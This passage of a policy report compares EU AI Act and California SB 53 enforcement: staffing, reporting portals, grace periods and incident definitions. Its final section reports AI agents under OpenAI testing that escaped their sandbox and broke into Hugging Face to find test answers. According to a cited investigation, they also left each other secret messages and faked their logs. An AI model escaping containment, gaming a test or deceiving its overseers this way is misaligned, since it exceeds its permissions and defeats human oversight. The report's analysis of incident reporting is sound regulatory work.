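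However, the Omnibus changed the AI Office's position in two ways. First, it removed the Commission's option of approving a code of practice through an implementing act, on the grounds that such codes have limited legal effect and that signing one does not create a presumption of compliance. This took a possible step out of the process. Second, it made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the developer of the underlying model, and of systems built into the largest online platforms. The AI Office took on this work in the same weeks that it was starting to enforce the model rules.

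### American start dates

California's SB 53 avoided this kind of dependency by leaving an agency almost nothing to define before the law could take effect. The statute itself defines which critical safety incidents qualify, sets a 15-day deadline for reporting them and lists what a report must include. On deadlines, SB 53 is more precise than the AI Act, which requires reporting "without undue delay" and leaves the number of days to a voluntary Code.

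California gave up a way to settle open questions before companies had to answer them. SB 53 does not specify when a company "discovers" an incident, what makes a different schedule for internal-use summaries "reasonable", or how detailed those summaries should be. In a normal rulemaking, an agency would have published draft answers, taken comments and issued a final text. Under SB 53, each developer decides for itself, and Cal OES learns of these decisions when the reports arrive.

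The Hugging Face break-in fell below the reporting threshold, according to Cal OES. A rule with worked examples could have shown developers in advance which escapes from a test environment had to be reported. It could not have widened the statute's definition, so the break-in might still have gone unreported. But legislators would have learned about the gap from a draft rule and might have closed it before an incident exposed it.

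SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the law's definitions of frontier models and developers. The legislature would then have to pass any changes, and most would take effect the following January under the state's default rule. So a definition found to be wrong in the spring could remain in force for the rest of the year or longer.

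New York allowed more time for a similar law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. This lead time of a little over a year is about four times California's. It gives the state a chance to set up the law's new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services before the first reports are due. It also means that New York will receive no reports under the law in 2026, when California's developers already have to file them.

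The federal Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), the cyberattack law discussed above, sets out a duty to report but, unlike SB 53, delays it until CISA issues a final rule defining which companies and incidents are covered. Companies therefore know that they will not have to report before the details are settled. But when CISA missed its deadline for the rule, this delayed the duty too. Even if the agency finished in September 2026, as it expected to in July, the final rule alone would have taken about 54 months. If California had written SB 53 the same way and moved at the same pace, developers would start reporting around March 2030.

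If an agency is late and the duties start on a fixed date, companies must comply with unclear rules and may guess wrong. When duties wait for a rule, companies lose nothing from the delay, but the public goes without the reports. Waiting for a rule also removes a source of pressure on the agency. The Code was finished ten weeks late but still before the duties began, whereas CISA missed its deadline and no company had to report in the meantime.

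### The case for grace periods

There are good reasons to delay enforcement after a law is passed. A company cannot write a useful report to a standard that nobody has published, and a rushed report may need so much correction that it also wastes the regulator's time. The Omnibus gives this as a reason for the high-risk delay. According to its recitals, late standards and late national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected, and starting on time risked a significant rise in costs. The Commission estimated that its original proposal could save €297 million to €433 million, although that figure covers the whole package, not just the later dates.

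This evidence is limited because the Commission did not carry out an impact assessment for the proposal. It considered the amendments technical and saw no alternative options worth comparing. It relied on its own analysis and on consultations in which many participants were businesses that stood to gain from a delay. These businesses may well have been right about the missing standards, which anyone could check, but their cost estimates deserve more caution.

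A grace period can also produce better rules. The Code, finished more than a year after the Act's adoption, supplies the specific deadlines and model reports that the Act lacks. If the duties had begun 94 days after adoption, as in California, providers would have had to comply from September 2024 with only the Act's general wording to guide them. They would have developed their own formats, and the AI Office might have found it harder to get them to change.

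The authority also needs this time to prepare. If it opens a case before it has staff, a procedure and secure document storage, it may lose in court or leak a trade secret, and either would make companies less willing to cooperate for years.

Between August 2025 and August 2026, the AI Office received notifications and talked to most of the major developers, but it saw only what they chose to show it. The objection that the regulator is blind in the meantime is therefore overstated but partly right. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported a complaint from the Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller European technology companies, that the Hugging Face intrusion had come just days before the Commission's power to fine took effect and that Europe had responded with silence.

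The timing makes this example weaker than it first appears. The AI Office had to wait only a few weeks before it could demand documents about the incident, and a company under that much public attention would have found it hard to destroy them. If the incident had happened in August 2025, the wait would have been a year. By then the models involved might have been out of use and some of the engineers might have left.

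A regulator learns by using its powers, so a law that postpones enforcement by a year also postpones the regulator's early mistakes and precedents. No single incident reveals this harm. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that urged the Commission to use its new powers, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years.

The arguments for a grace period make a good case for delaying fines, since it seems unfair to punish a company for misreading a rule that the authority has not yet explained. They also support some delay before evaluations, which require expert staff and secure access to a model. They do much less to explain why the AI Office had to wait until August 2026 to demand a document. Most providers of newly released models already had to keep their technical documentation ready, and the AI Office needed no new standard or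 implementing act to ask for it.

Companies that were already inclined to cooperate may speak more freely when an answer cannot lead to a penalty, which is one possible defence of the delay. For the others, the Act could have let the AI Office demand documents from the first day and held back only the fines for a year. Companies that refused would have faced no immediate penalty, but the AI Office would have known which ones they were.

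## Hiring people who can read the reports

Even with the power to demand documents from the first day, the AI Office would have needed people who could tell a sound document from a misleading one. Any careful official can check a release date or confirm that a company has a copyright policy, but claims about dangerous capabilities, incidents and security are much harder to judge.

Suppose a company reports that its model failed a test of whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. The model may be harmless, or the test may have been too weak. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of 20 will usually fail if the testers try once, but over 50 independent attempts it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. So an official has to ask how many attempts the testers made, what tools they gave the model, whether it lacked the ability or only refused to use it, and whether the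 company tested the version it released.

Incident reports require different skills. When an AI agent has done something harmful, the evidence may be a log of thousands of actions. Someone has to work out from the log whether the model's behaviour or a badly sealed test environment caused the harm, and whether the company's fix would prevent a repeat. Security claims need another kind of expert, because a promise that model weights are protected means little until the reader knows which attackers the company planned for and how many employees can copy the files.

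Few people can judge all of this, so an authority needs a team in place before the reports arrive. If a company meets the Code of Practice's two-day deadline but the authority then spends a month looking for an expert, the short deadline has achieved very little.

### What the AI Office's staff figures count

In February 2024, Euronews (2024) reported a plan for an AI Office of about 100 people, 80 recruited from elsewhere and 20 transferred from within the Commission. The Commission was not counting on extra money from the EU's budget for 2021 to 2027. By May, the planned staff had grown to more than 140 for the office's start on 16 June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024).

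The EU AI Office took about two years to reach a staff of more than 140. *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the office had 100 people in May 2025 and planned to have 140 by the end of that year. In the autumn, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported more than 125 staff and a plan to recruit another 35 by December, which would have brought the total to about 160. Around June 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the office employed more than 140 people (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

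These totals are a poor measure of the supervision of advanced models, because most of the office's units do other work. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists six units, including ones for robotics, health and "AI for societal good". Only the AI safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit work mainly on enforcement. An opinion piece in the European Business Review made the same objection and argued that the other tasks should have their own staff.

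| Figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 125 | Autumn 2025; still on the Commission's page in May 2026 | The whole AI Office |
| More than 140 | Around June 2026 | The whole AI Office |
| 71 | Late July 2026 | The safety and compliance units together |
| 36 or 37 | Late July 2026 | The safety unit alone |
| Over 40 | Around June 2026 | The safety unit alone, by Virkkunen's count |
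| 38 | Announced on 31 July 2026 | Additional people for the AI Office |
| About 40 | Expected during 2027 | New contract posts in the safety and compliance units |

The figure of 36 comes from Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article that draws on Politico, gives 37. Virkkunen's "over 40" may include people on other types of contract, but the difference is too small to matter much. It is more misleading to treat the 36 as the EU's entire enforcement staff, as the Czech site AI Founders did in *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives 71 for the two enforcement units together, and national authorities have their own staff.

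The 38 additional people are probably for the work that the Omnibus would bring to the AI Office. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) described them as people who would begin monitoring AI companies, which sounds as though they would double the safety unit. But in November 2025, *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the office wanted 53 more people for the Omnibus work. A Commission presentation in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025) confirms the number and adds that 15 of the 53 could come from internal redeployment, which would leave 38.

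That leaves exactly 38. If the match is not a coincidence, the new people are mainly for supervising AI systems, such as chatbots whose provider also developed the underlying model, and would add much less to the team that examines the models themselves. They may not all have started in 2026. The roughly 40 contract posts that Politis expects during 2027 could well be the same ones, since the numbers are close and the Commission was already advertising them that summer.

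### Why hiring was slow

For its first year and a half, the safety unit had no permanent head, so Lucilla Sioli, who runs the whole AI Office, filled in. In December 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission had filled the post. Delescluse took over in January 2026, seven months before the enforcement powers began. According to tportal, he has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience of EU telecommunications policy, but no direct experience in AI safety. That background may suit a manager who has to get decisions through the Commission, but it means the unit's technical judgement has to come from his staff.

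Pay is one obstacle. Transformer found recent AI Office vacancies with salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, and EU staff pay little tax. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that these would be good salaries in almost any other sector. But technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, said the EU's rigid pay scales leave little room to offer more.

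Selection is also slow, taking several months. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for stronger AI safety rules, told Transformer that some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The office probably loses its best applicants first, because they have the most offers.

Nationality further limits whom the AI Office can hire. Transformer describes EU citizenship as a requirement for the office's staff, although the Commission told Kroet that EU institutions may employ others under certain conditions. Using that exception is politically risky. In 2023 the Commission chose an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as its chief competition economist, and she withdrew after a backlash that included criticism from French President Macron. Officials also feel pressure to balance staff among the 27 member states. Baneth doubted that any formal rule requires this and thought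 it was more likely an unspoken political wish.

AI laboratories compete for the same people, and the European pool is small. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that sought-after European experts often move to the United States for higher pay or choose cities such as London and Paris over Brussels. The AI Office has still made some good hires, including one early recruit to its safety unit from Google and another from the UK's AI Security Institute. However, at least two of the office's staff moved to the institute in 2025.

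It's hard to say which of these causes matters most. The Commission received "dozens of applications" for the post of lead scientific adviser but still hadn't filled it five months after applications closed. A shortage of applicants can't be the whole explanation in that case, although many of them may have been unsuitable. The post was also more senior than most, and the Commission had said it would prefer a European, so ordinary technical jobs may have had a different problem.

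The British institute grew much faster. By August 2025 it had around 250 people, about 90 of them technical. *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, reports that in under three months the institute hired people with more than 50 years of combined experience at leading AI laboratories. The institute can hire most nationalities for many technical roles, pay above normal civil service rates and avoid much of the usual bureaucracy. It also started with £100 million, while the AI Office had €46.5 million. The comparison shows that a government can hire quickly, but because the institute had all these advantages at once, it doesn't show which change the AI Office should make first. The institute also had no AI law to enforce, which left it freer to concentrate on research staff.

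### How many people would be enough

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the safety and compliance units alone should have at least 200 staff, almost three times the 71 they had in July 2026. In September 2026, according to AI Founders, eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission to expand from 36 people to 160 by 2030. The piece in the European Business Review noted for comparison that Virkkunen had promised 200 staff to enforce the EU's law on online platforms.

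None of these reports gives a workload calculation, so the numbers are best treated as informed judgements about scale. When the Commission asked for its 53 posts, it did estimate that national authorities would need 117 people between them to do the same supervision. But that estimate covers AI systems and does not help much with models.

In a letter, the Swiss think tank Pour Demain and others argue that the most demanding duties in the AI Act rest on what providers declare about themselves, according to Uuk's (2026) summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify those claims, including how much compute a company used and what its evaluations found. They don't specify how many staff this would require.

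Verifying reports takes many more officials than reading them. If ten providers each release three systemic-risk models a year, and three officials spend four weeks on each model report, the 30 reports take 360 person-weeks, or about eight full-time people working 44 weeks each. If the authority also runs its own tests on each model, and each test takes eight people eight weeks, it needs about 44 more people. These inputs are invented, but under similar assumptions the safety unit as it stood in July 2026 could have read every report it received but tested only some of the models. It would also have had incidents, investigations and guidance to handle.

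AI Founders expected that with so few officials, enforcement would be selective and driven by complaints. Relying on complaints could work for a missing copyright policy, which a rightsholder will notice, but it works badly for a flawed biological-risk evaluation, because the people who could complain about it mostly work for the company.

### The scientific panel and the adviser

The Commission has two sources of scientific advice outside its ordinary units. One is the scientific panel, whose 60 members it appointed in June 2026. By November the panel had a chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and a vice-chair, Nicolas Moës. That month they met the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, and the AI Board, which represents member states, to discuss how the bodies could work together. So more than five months after its appointment, the panel was still putting part of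 its effort into organising itself.

The panel's 60 experts are independent advisers, not full-time officials. If each gave two days a month, together they would do about as much work as six full-time employees. The panel is probably most useful for its range of expertise, since a safety unit of about 40 people will not have a specialist in every kind of risk.

The lead scientific adviser took longer to appoint. The Commission advertised the post in November 2024 and closed applications in December, but a year later it still hadn't filled the post. By the beginning of August 2026, about 19 months after applications closed, it had appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor of computer science at Oxford. Until then, the office lacked the person who was supposed to guide its testing of models. According to the Commission, Abate will advise on innovation and adoption as well as on testing and evaluation.

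### California's posts had to wait for a budget

In California, the timing of new posts depended on the state budget year, which runs from 1 July to 30 June. SB 53 became law three months into a budget year, and developers' duties began three months later. New money for the law would normally come in the next budget year, which starts six months after those duties began.

The Senate Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), for a hearing on 5 March, lists the governor's proposals. The Department of Justice, which the Attorney General runs, would get eight posts for SB 53, at a cost of $2.2 million in the first year and $2.1 million a year after that. Cal OES would get two posts and $618,000 a year. The committee's staff recommended holding both requests open, which put off the decision. It remains unconfirmed whether the legislature approved them in the final budget and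 when anyone started work.

If it did approve them, the money became available on 1 July 2026 at the earliest, six months after developers' duties began and nine months after enactment. If the agencies then took three months to recruit, the new staff would have started in October, nine months after the duties began. The Hugging Face break-in happened in July, so if OpenAI had sent Cal OES a report straight away, existing staff would almost certainly have had to assess it.

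Cal OES requested the two posts to "establish a mechanism" for reporting incidents and submitting the confidential summaries, even though developers had needed a way to do both since January. The agency must have relied on existing staff for the interim arrangements, and may have done so for the portal too. The administration also told the committee that late amendments had kept Cal OES's costs out of the bill's fiscal analysis. That analysis therefore gave legislators no estimate of what the agency would need.

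Cal OES has other staff to draw on, with 1,914 positions in the proposed budget. It also oversees the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, whose specialists could help with a report of a cyberattack but are less likely to be able to judge an evaluation of biological risk. For comparison, the same agenda includes a proposal for three posts at Cal OES to help cities and counties include pets in their evacuation plans.

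SB 53 gives the Department of Justice the job of suing developers, so its eight posts are less generous than they look. The department's request for a separate team on illegal online gambling gives a rough idea of what a few posts can do. The department expected two attorneys, a legal secretary and outside consultants to handle one or two cases at a time, each lasting around three years. An SB 53 case might go faster, but one that began in October 2026 and took as long would end in late 2029.

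### What outside experts can replace

Headcount is an imperfect measure of what an authority can do, because it doesn't distinguish a lawyer from a machine-learning engineer or reflect the 18 months in which the safety unit had no permanent head. Virkkunen said that most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, which probably makes the unit better at judging hacking risks than biological ones. Voss, who had asked for more staff in 2024, complained in the autumn of 2026 that the Commission's methods do not suit fast-changing developments (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). If he is right, hiring alone will not fix the problem.

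An authority can also use outside experts. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports the Commission department that contains the AI Office, and Anthropic has offered ENISA access to its Mythos model. Under the AI Act, the Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Contractors suit this work because each test has a clear beginning and end, and an authority may need a biologist for six weeks and then not again for a year. California's gambling team planned to use consultants and expert witnesses in a similar way.

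But outside experts can't make the authority's decisions. A contractor can report that a company's evaluation was too weak, but only the Commission can order the company to repeat it or keep the model off the market. Officials then have to defend that decision against the company's specialists, perhaps in court. They will struggle if nobody on the staff understands the contractor's work.

Someone on staff also has to notice when a report needs closer review. A generalist may see nothing wrong with an evaluation that tested an older version of a model, and so have no reason to call an expert. Borrowed experts help least at this stage because they usually see a document only after an official has decided to send it to them.

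Conflicts of interest also limit the supply of qualified people. Those who know a company's models well have often worked for it or hope to, which also narrowed the Commission's choice of panel members. Contractors take what they have learned with them when they leave, while an official who has read four of a company's reports can spot that the fifth omits a test the earlier ones included.

Headcount is still a useful measure, especially when it is very low. Going from 71 people to 80 might change little if the new staff have the wrong skills. At Cal OES, the first specialist could allow the office to ask a developer good questions about a report instead of just storing it. Two posts could provide that ability, but if one person left, the state would lose half its dedicated team and have to recruit again while developers' 15-day deadlines continued to run.

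## Reporting forms and secure channels

Before any of these officials can judge a report, the intake channel has to deliver it unaltered and without anyone else reading it on the way.

### What an intake channel has to do

Suppose a developer finds that its model will help make a nerve agent if a user words the request a certain way, and that several users have already discovered the wording. The developer reports this to the government.

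The authority first has to confirm that the developer sent the report. Email addresses are easy to forge, and a hoax could waste a specialist's week or trick an official into revealing sensitive information in the reply. The sender's identity also matters in California because Cal OES must review reports from developers but not from the public. Giving each company's named contact a login solves most of this problem.

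The file needs protection because anyone who intercepts it could read its wording. Encryption stops outsiders from reading it in transit, and a checksum (a short code calculated from the file's contents) shows whether someone has altered it. The authority also has to limit which of its staff can open the report after it arrives.

Someone then has to decide how urgent the report is. If the wording still works, an official should read the report that day, while a routine summary can wait. Under the Code of Practice's two-day deadline, a company may well send a report on a Saturday, and if the authority opens it on Monday, another two days have passed. Software can do the first sorting if a form asks for the type of harm, but an official has to read a letter to find out whether it is urgent.

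The nerve agent report should go to a chemist, and a report about stolen model weights to a security engineer. Either reader will probably have questions, such as which versions of the model have the flaw and whether the fix works. If the channel can't carry questions and answers, the most sensitive details may end up in ordinary emails. The authority also has to control who else receives a copy. The police or a federal agency may have a good reason to ask for one, but every copy raises the risk of a leak.

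Few AI reports would be as dangerous in the wrong hands as this one, but many would contain something worth stealing. A report might describe a security flaw that the company has not yet fixed, or the abilities of a model that competitors don't know about. It can also expose weaknesses in a victim's systems, as a full account of how OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face would have to do.

An ordinary email inbox protects this material poorly, because several employees may share access to it and anyone can forward a message by mistake. A company's lawyers might therefore advise it to report as little as the law allows. SB 53 requires only a "short and plain statement" of what happened, so a developer could probably comply by writing that a model had evaded a safeguard and offering to explain by phone. There is no public evidence that any developer has done this.

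### When California's portal opened

When Gray and Noveroske wrote on 29 January, Cal OES offered only interim contact details. By 11 May, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page linked to a secure portal. Cal OES gives no launch date there, so the portal could have opened at any time between late January and 11 May.

The portal therefore opened between about 28 and 130 days after the duties began, or between 122 and 224 days after enactment. The agency's budget request for posts to "establish" the mechanism came before legislators on 5 March, but this doesn't narrow the range. The state drafts such requests well in advance, so the portal could already have been running by then.

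The portal's opening date matters most for the confidential summaries of internal use. If a large developer followed the default three-month schedule from 1 January, its first summary was due around the start of April, and it is unclear whether the portal was open by then.

Developers and members of the public use the same portal. Cal OES describes it as secure and confidential but does not explain on the page how it verifies senders or who reads reports first. It may omit this for security reasons, but a company would want to know before deciding how much detail to include in a report.

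Follow-up is the weakest part of California's system, and the portal can't fix it. Under SB 53's section on incident reports (reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack), a developer that learns more after its first report "may" send an amended one but does not have to. The section also gives Cal OES no power to make the developer answer questions.

The same section lets Cal OES accept a federal reporting scheme in place of its own, if the federal requirements are substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer that opts in would then comply with SB 53 by following the federal rules. Companies would not have to report the same event twice, but Cal OES could stop receiving incident reports from those that opted in, because the federal rules don't have to require reports to California.

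### Confidentiality and the annual summary

SB 53's exemption from the state's public records law also covers reports from protected whistleblowers. The exemption does not depend on the portal, so it should apply to a report that a developer emailed in January. It prevents a competitor or journalist from obtaining a report on request, but it does not protect against a hacker or a careless official.

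The law also requires Cal OES to let only staff with a "specific need to know" see reports related to internal use, and to protect those reports from unauthorised access. It does not repeat these requirements for reports of incidents involving a model that the public uses, although they can be just as sensitive. Cal OES could apply the same precautions to both.

The Attorney General and Cal OES may pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The clause does not cover the internal-use summaries, so it is less clear whether Cal OES could share them. Legislators may therefore have no obvious way to see the documents that could give the earliest warning about an unreleased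 model.

From 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an anonymised annual digest of incidents, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets, security or public safety. SB 53 applies to only a few companies, so their incidents are harder to anonymise than thousands of hospital errors. If Cal OES reviewed two incidents in a year, almost any useful detail could let a reader match one of them to a news story, so the digest may contain little more than a count.

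Even a count of reports would be useful to legislators. A total of zero for 2026, a year of well-publicised AI break-ins, would suggest that the law's definition is too narrow or that companies are not reporting. The digest does not have to cover the internal-use summaries, so it may not show how many the government received.

### The EU's incident form

The AI Office also started with email, at least for the notice that a provider must send when its model reaches the systemic-risk threshold. *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a 2025 Commission page copied by Sorbonne University's AI centre (SCAI), gives an ordinary email address for these notices. By 28 April 2026, the European Commission's own page of the same title stated that providers "must use" a platform called EU SEND to submit notifications, incident reports, safety frameworks and model reports. Providers that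 have not signed the Code also use it to explain how they intend to comply.

The Commission already had this platform. According to the European Commission's *EU SEND* page, its competition department has used the system since November 2023. It encrypts messages, uses checksums, requires a two-factor login and keeps a record of each transmission. It replaced an older system, eTrustEx. According to the Commission's *Open e-TrustEx* page, eTrustEx had been in use since 2009 and was a substitute for expensive registered post. A lack of suitable software is therefore an unlikely reason for starting with a mailbox.

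The Commission published its form for serious incidents on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. By then, the duty to report had applied for 94 days. The form came as PDF and Word files, as MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025) records. A provider fills it in and uploads it to EU SEND. (A different draft form, which the Commission put out for consultation that September, is for high-risk AI systems, whose providers will report to national authorities.)

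act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, an article from a network of law firms, lists what a provider has to report. The initial report covers the start and end dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the available evidence. It also covers the provider's response and anything it recommends that the authorities do. Later the provider adds a root cause analysis, with the inputs and outputs that led to the incident and any safeguards that failed, and any related patterns it has noticed, such as near misses. A provider that doesn't yet know something can record the gap and send the rest.

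These items and the deadlines come from the Code. Besides the two-day limit for critical infrastructure, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The deadline for a breach is shorter than the one for a death, perhaps because officials may still be able to contain a breach. The company must then send an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. SB 53 doesn't require the updates or the final report.

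act legal points out that the form has no field to mark a report as initial, intermediate or final. This is a minor fault but an annoying one, since an official with three versions of a report has to work out which is the latest.

Providers can use the form to show compliance with the Act's reporting duty, but they may use another format. The Commission has stated that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, although act legal is cautious about whether this will hold in practice. The Act requires only that the report reach the AI Office and does not name a platform, so although EU SEND sounds more compulsory than the form, it seems doubtful that the Commission could fine a company just for emailing a complete report.

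The 94-day delay probably did little harm. The Code had listed the same information since July 2025, so a careful provider could have made its own form. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission also promised that, until August 2026, the AI Office would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they did not fully carry out all their commitments right away.

### Whistleblowers and complaints

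An incident form depends on the developer to report its own failures. The AI Office has three other channels for people who suspect a company has broken the rules.

| Channel | Who may use it | What it covers | Anonymous? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider | General-purpose models, and AI systems that the AI Office supervises | Yes | Launched 24 November 2025 |
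| Complaints tool | Any person or organisation | AI systems that the AI Office supervises, but not duties on models | No | Launch date unknown; page last updated 31 July 2026 |
| Downstream-provider channel | Companies that build an AI system on another company's model | Duties on general-purpose models | No | Published 31 July 2026 |

*EU AI Office Launches Whistleblower Tool To Report AI Act Breaches* (Ancenys, 2025) gives the date of the first launch. Employees, contractors, shareholders and board members are among those who may use the tool (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). A secure inbox lets officials ask follow-up questions while the whistleblower stays anonymous, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page.

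Legal protection for EU whistleblowers took longer. BABL AI's *EU Launches Secure Whistleblower Tool to Report Suspected AI Act Violations* notes that the EU's whistleblower directive would not cover reports about the AI Act until August 2026, unless they also concerned an area already covered, such as product safety or data privacy. For about eight months, most whistleblowers had to rely on anonymity, which is weak protection when only a few people at a company know about a failed test. California's law protected covered employees against retaliation from the start.

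The general complaints tool is open to consumers, companies and public-interest groups, according to the Latvian central bank's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* page states that the tool does not cover complaints about the duties on general-purpose models.

Those complaints go through the third channel, which the European Commission opened two days before its enforcement powers began. In *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the Commission asks companies to email a signed form with reasons and, where possible, evidence. The evidence could include confidential documents about the model, so ordinary email is a surprising choice for an office that already uses EU SEND.

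Few companies may want to use this channel. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that, under the privacy statement, the Commission keeps personal data for ten years after closing a case, and the company under complaint can get access to the file to defend itself. A small software firm would have to accuse by name a supplier it may depend on.

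People who neither work for a model's provider nor build products on the model have no form of their own for reporting a breach of the model rules. An independent security researcher who discovers that a model is dangerous could be in this position, as could a company attacked by someone else's AI agents. Either could still write to the AI Office. California's portal accepts incident reports from anyone, although Cal OES may leave them unread.

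### How much a late portal matters

A developer could send Cal OES a report by email or letter from the first day. Few companies have to report. If six large developers each sent a summary every three months, Cal OES would receive 24 a year, and one employee could copy the main facts into a spreadsheet. At this scale, comparing the summaries without a standard form would be tedious but possible.

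Losing a report is a bigger risk. A letter sent to a general address may sit with someone who doesn't recognise what it is. If the agency finds it on day 30 and the developer says it arrived on day 14, it may be hard to establish whether the developer met its deadline. A portal that issues a dated receipt prevents this dispute by recording when the report arrived.

If a company leaves out details because it does not trust the channel, officials can ask for them later, but by then the details may be gone. The Commission wants providers to track information before an incident because, as act legal puts it, such information is often "dispersed, ephemeral, and easily lost". The first internal-use summaries are also the baseline for later ones, so if a company's first summary is a vague one-page letter, officials will struggle to tell whether its risks have grown by the autumn.

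The questions on a form probably matter more than the date it went online. An official would learn more from the EU's Word file, even if it arrived by email, than from the four items that SB 53 requires on California's form, however secure the portal is. The statute doesn't appear to forbid other questions, so Cal OES could add optional ones about evidence, causes and failed safeguards without a new law, although developers could leave them blank.

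## What the authorities had learned by late 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents under test broke into the systems of organisations unconnected to the tests. By then California had a working portal, and the AI Office had a form, a secure platform and, from 2 August, the power to demand answers. The incidents therefore show how much each authority could learn from its reporting rules once the basics were in place.

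The best-known case is the Hugging Face break-in. It began on 9 July while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. The agents escaped from the test to look for the test's answers on Hugging Face's systems. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack with its testing.

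Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible (Arnold and Llerena 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). OpenAI also told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. According to KQED's account of that statement, OpenAI did not name the authorities, so it is unclear whether California's were among them.

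### SB 53's definition against the facts

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The Hugging Face case clearly falls outside three of them.

| What SB 53 counts | The Hugging Face case | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or injury | The agents were after test answers, and nobody died or suffered an injury | No |
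| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | No deaths or injuries, and damage nowhere near $1 billion | No |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents for a time, without injury to anyone | No |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Signs of deception, but a disputed link to catastrophic risk | Arguable |

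Whether OpenAI had to report therefore depended on the deception clause. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions, and one could still argue that they had only used every available means to solve the task. In late August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation that, according to Mission Local, found the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. It is hard to see why a model would fake its logs except to mislead whoever reads them.

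The law's exclusion covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception. KQED read it too broadly in reporting that it expressly covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, because, as Arnold and Llerena point out, OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill. The exclusion is meant for tests like an earlier one KQED describes. In April, a researcher asked an early Mythos model from Anthropic to escape from a sealed system and get in touch once it was out, and it did. Requiring a report each time a model passed such a test would discourage companies from running them.

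The link to catastrophic risk is the hardest part of the clause to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena note that autonomous hacking ability raises the possible consequences of an agent's actions, but so do most improvements in AI models, and this incident was a long way from mass injury or a billion dollars of damage. However, the clause requires only that the event demonstrate increased risk. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models escaping their developer's control, and OpenAI's agents did both on a small scale. A court could reasonably decide either way.

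On 10 August, about two weeks before METR published its findings, Cal OES deputy director Jonathan Snow told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Mission Local does not report which part of the definition he thought the hack did not meet. As of September, the agency had not publicly changed its position. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

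That is a fair concern for an agency that had requested two posts for this work. But a definition could include escapes like this one without covering every cybersecurity incident. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its evaluation runs and found three in which its models had entered outside organisations' systems. A small office could read three reports, but attempted escapes would presumably be more common, so a duty to report those as well would need more staff.

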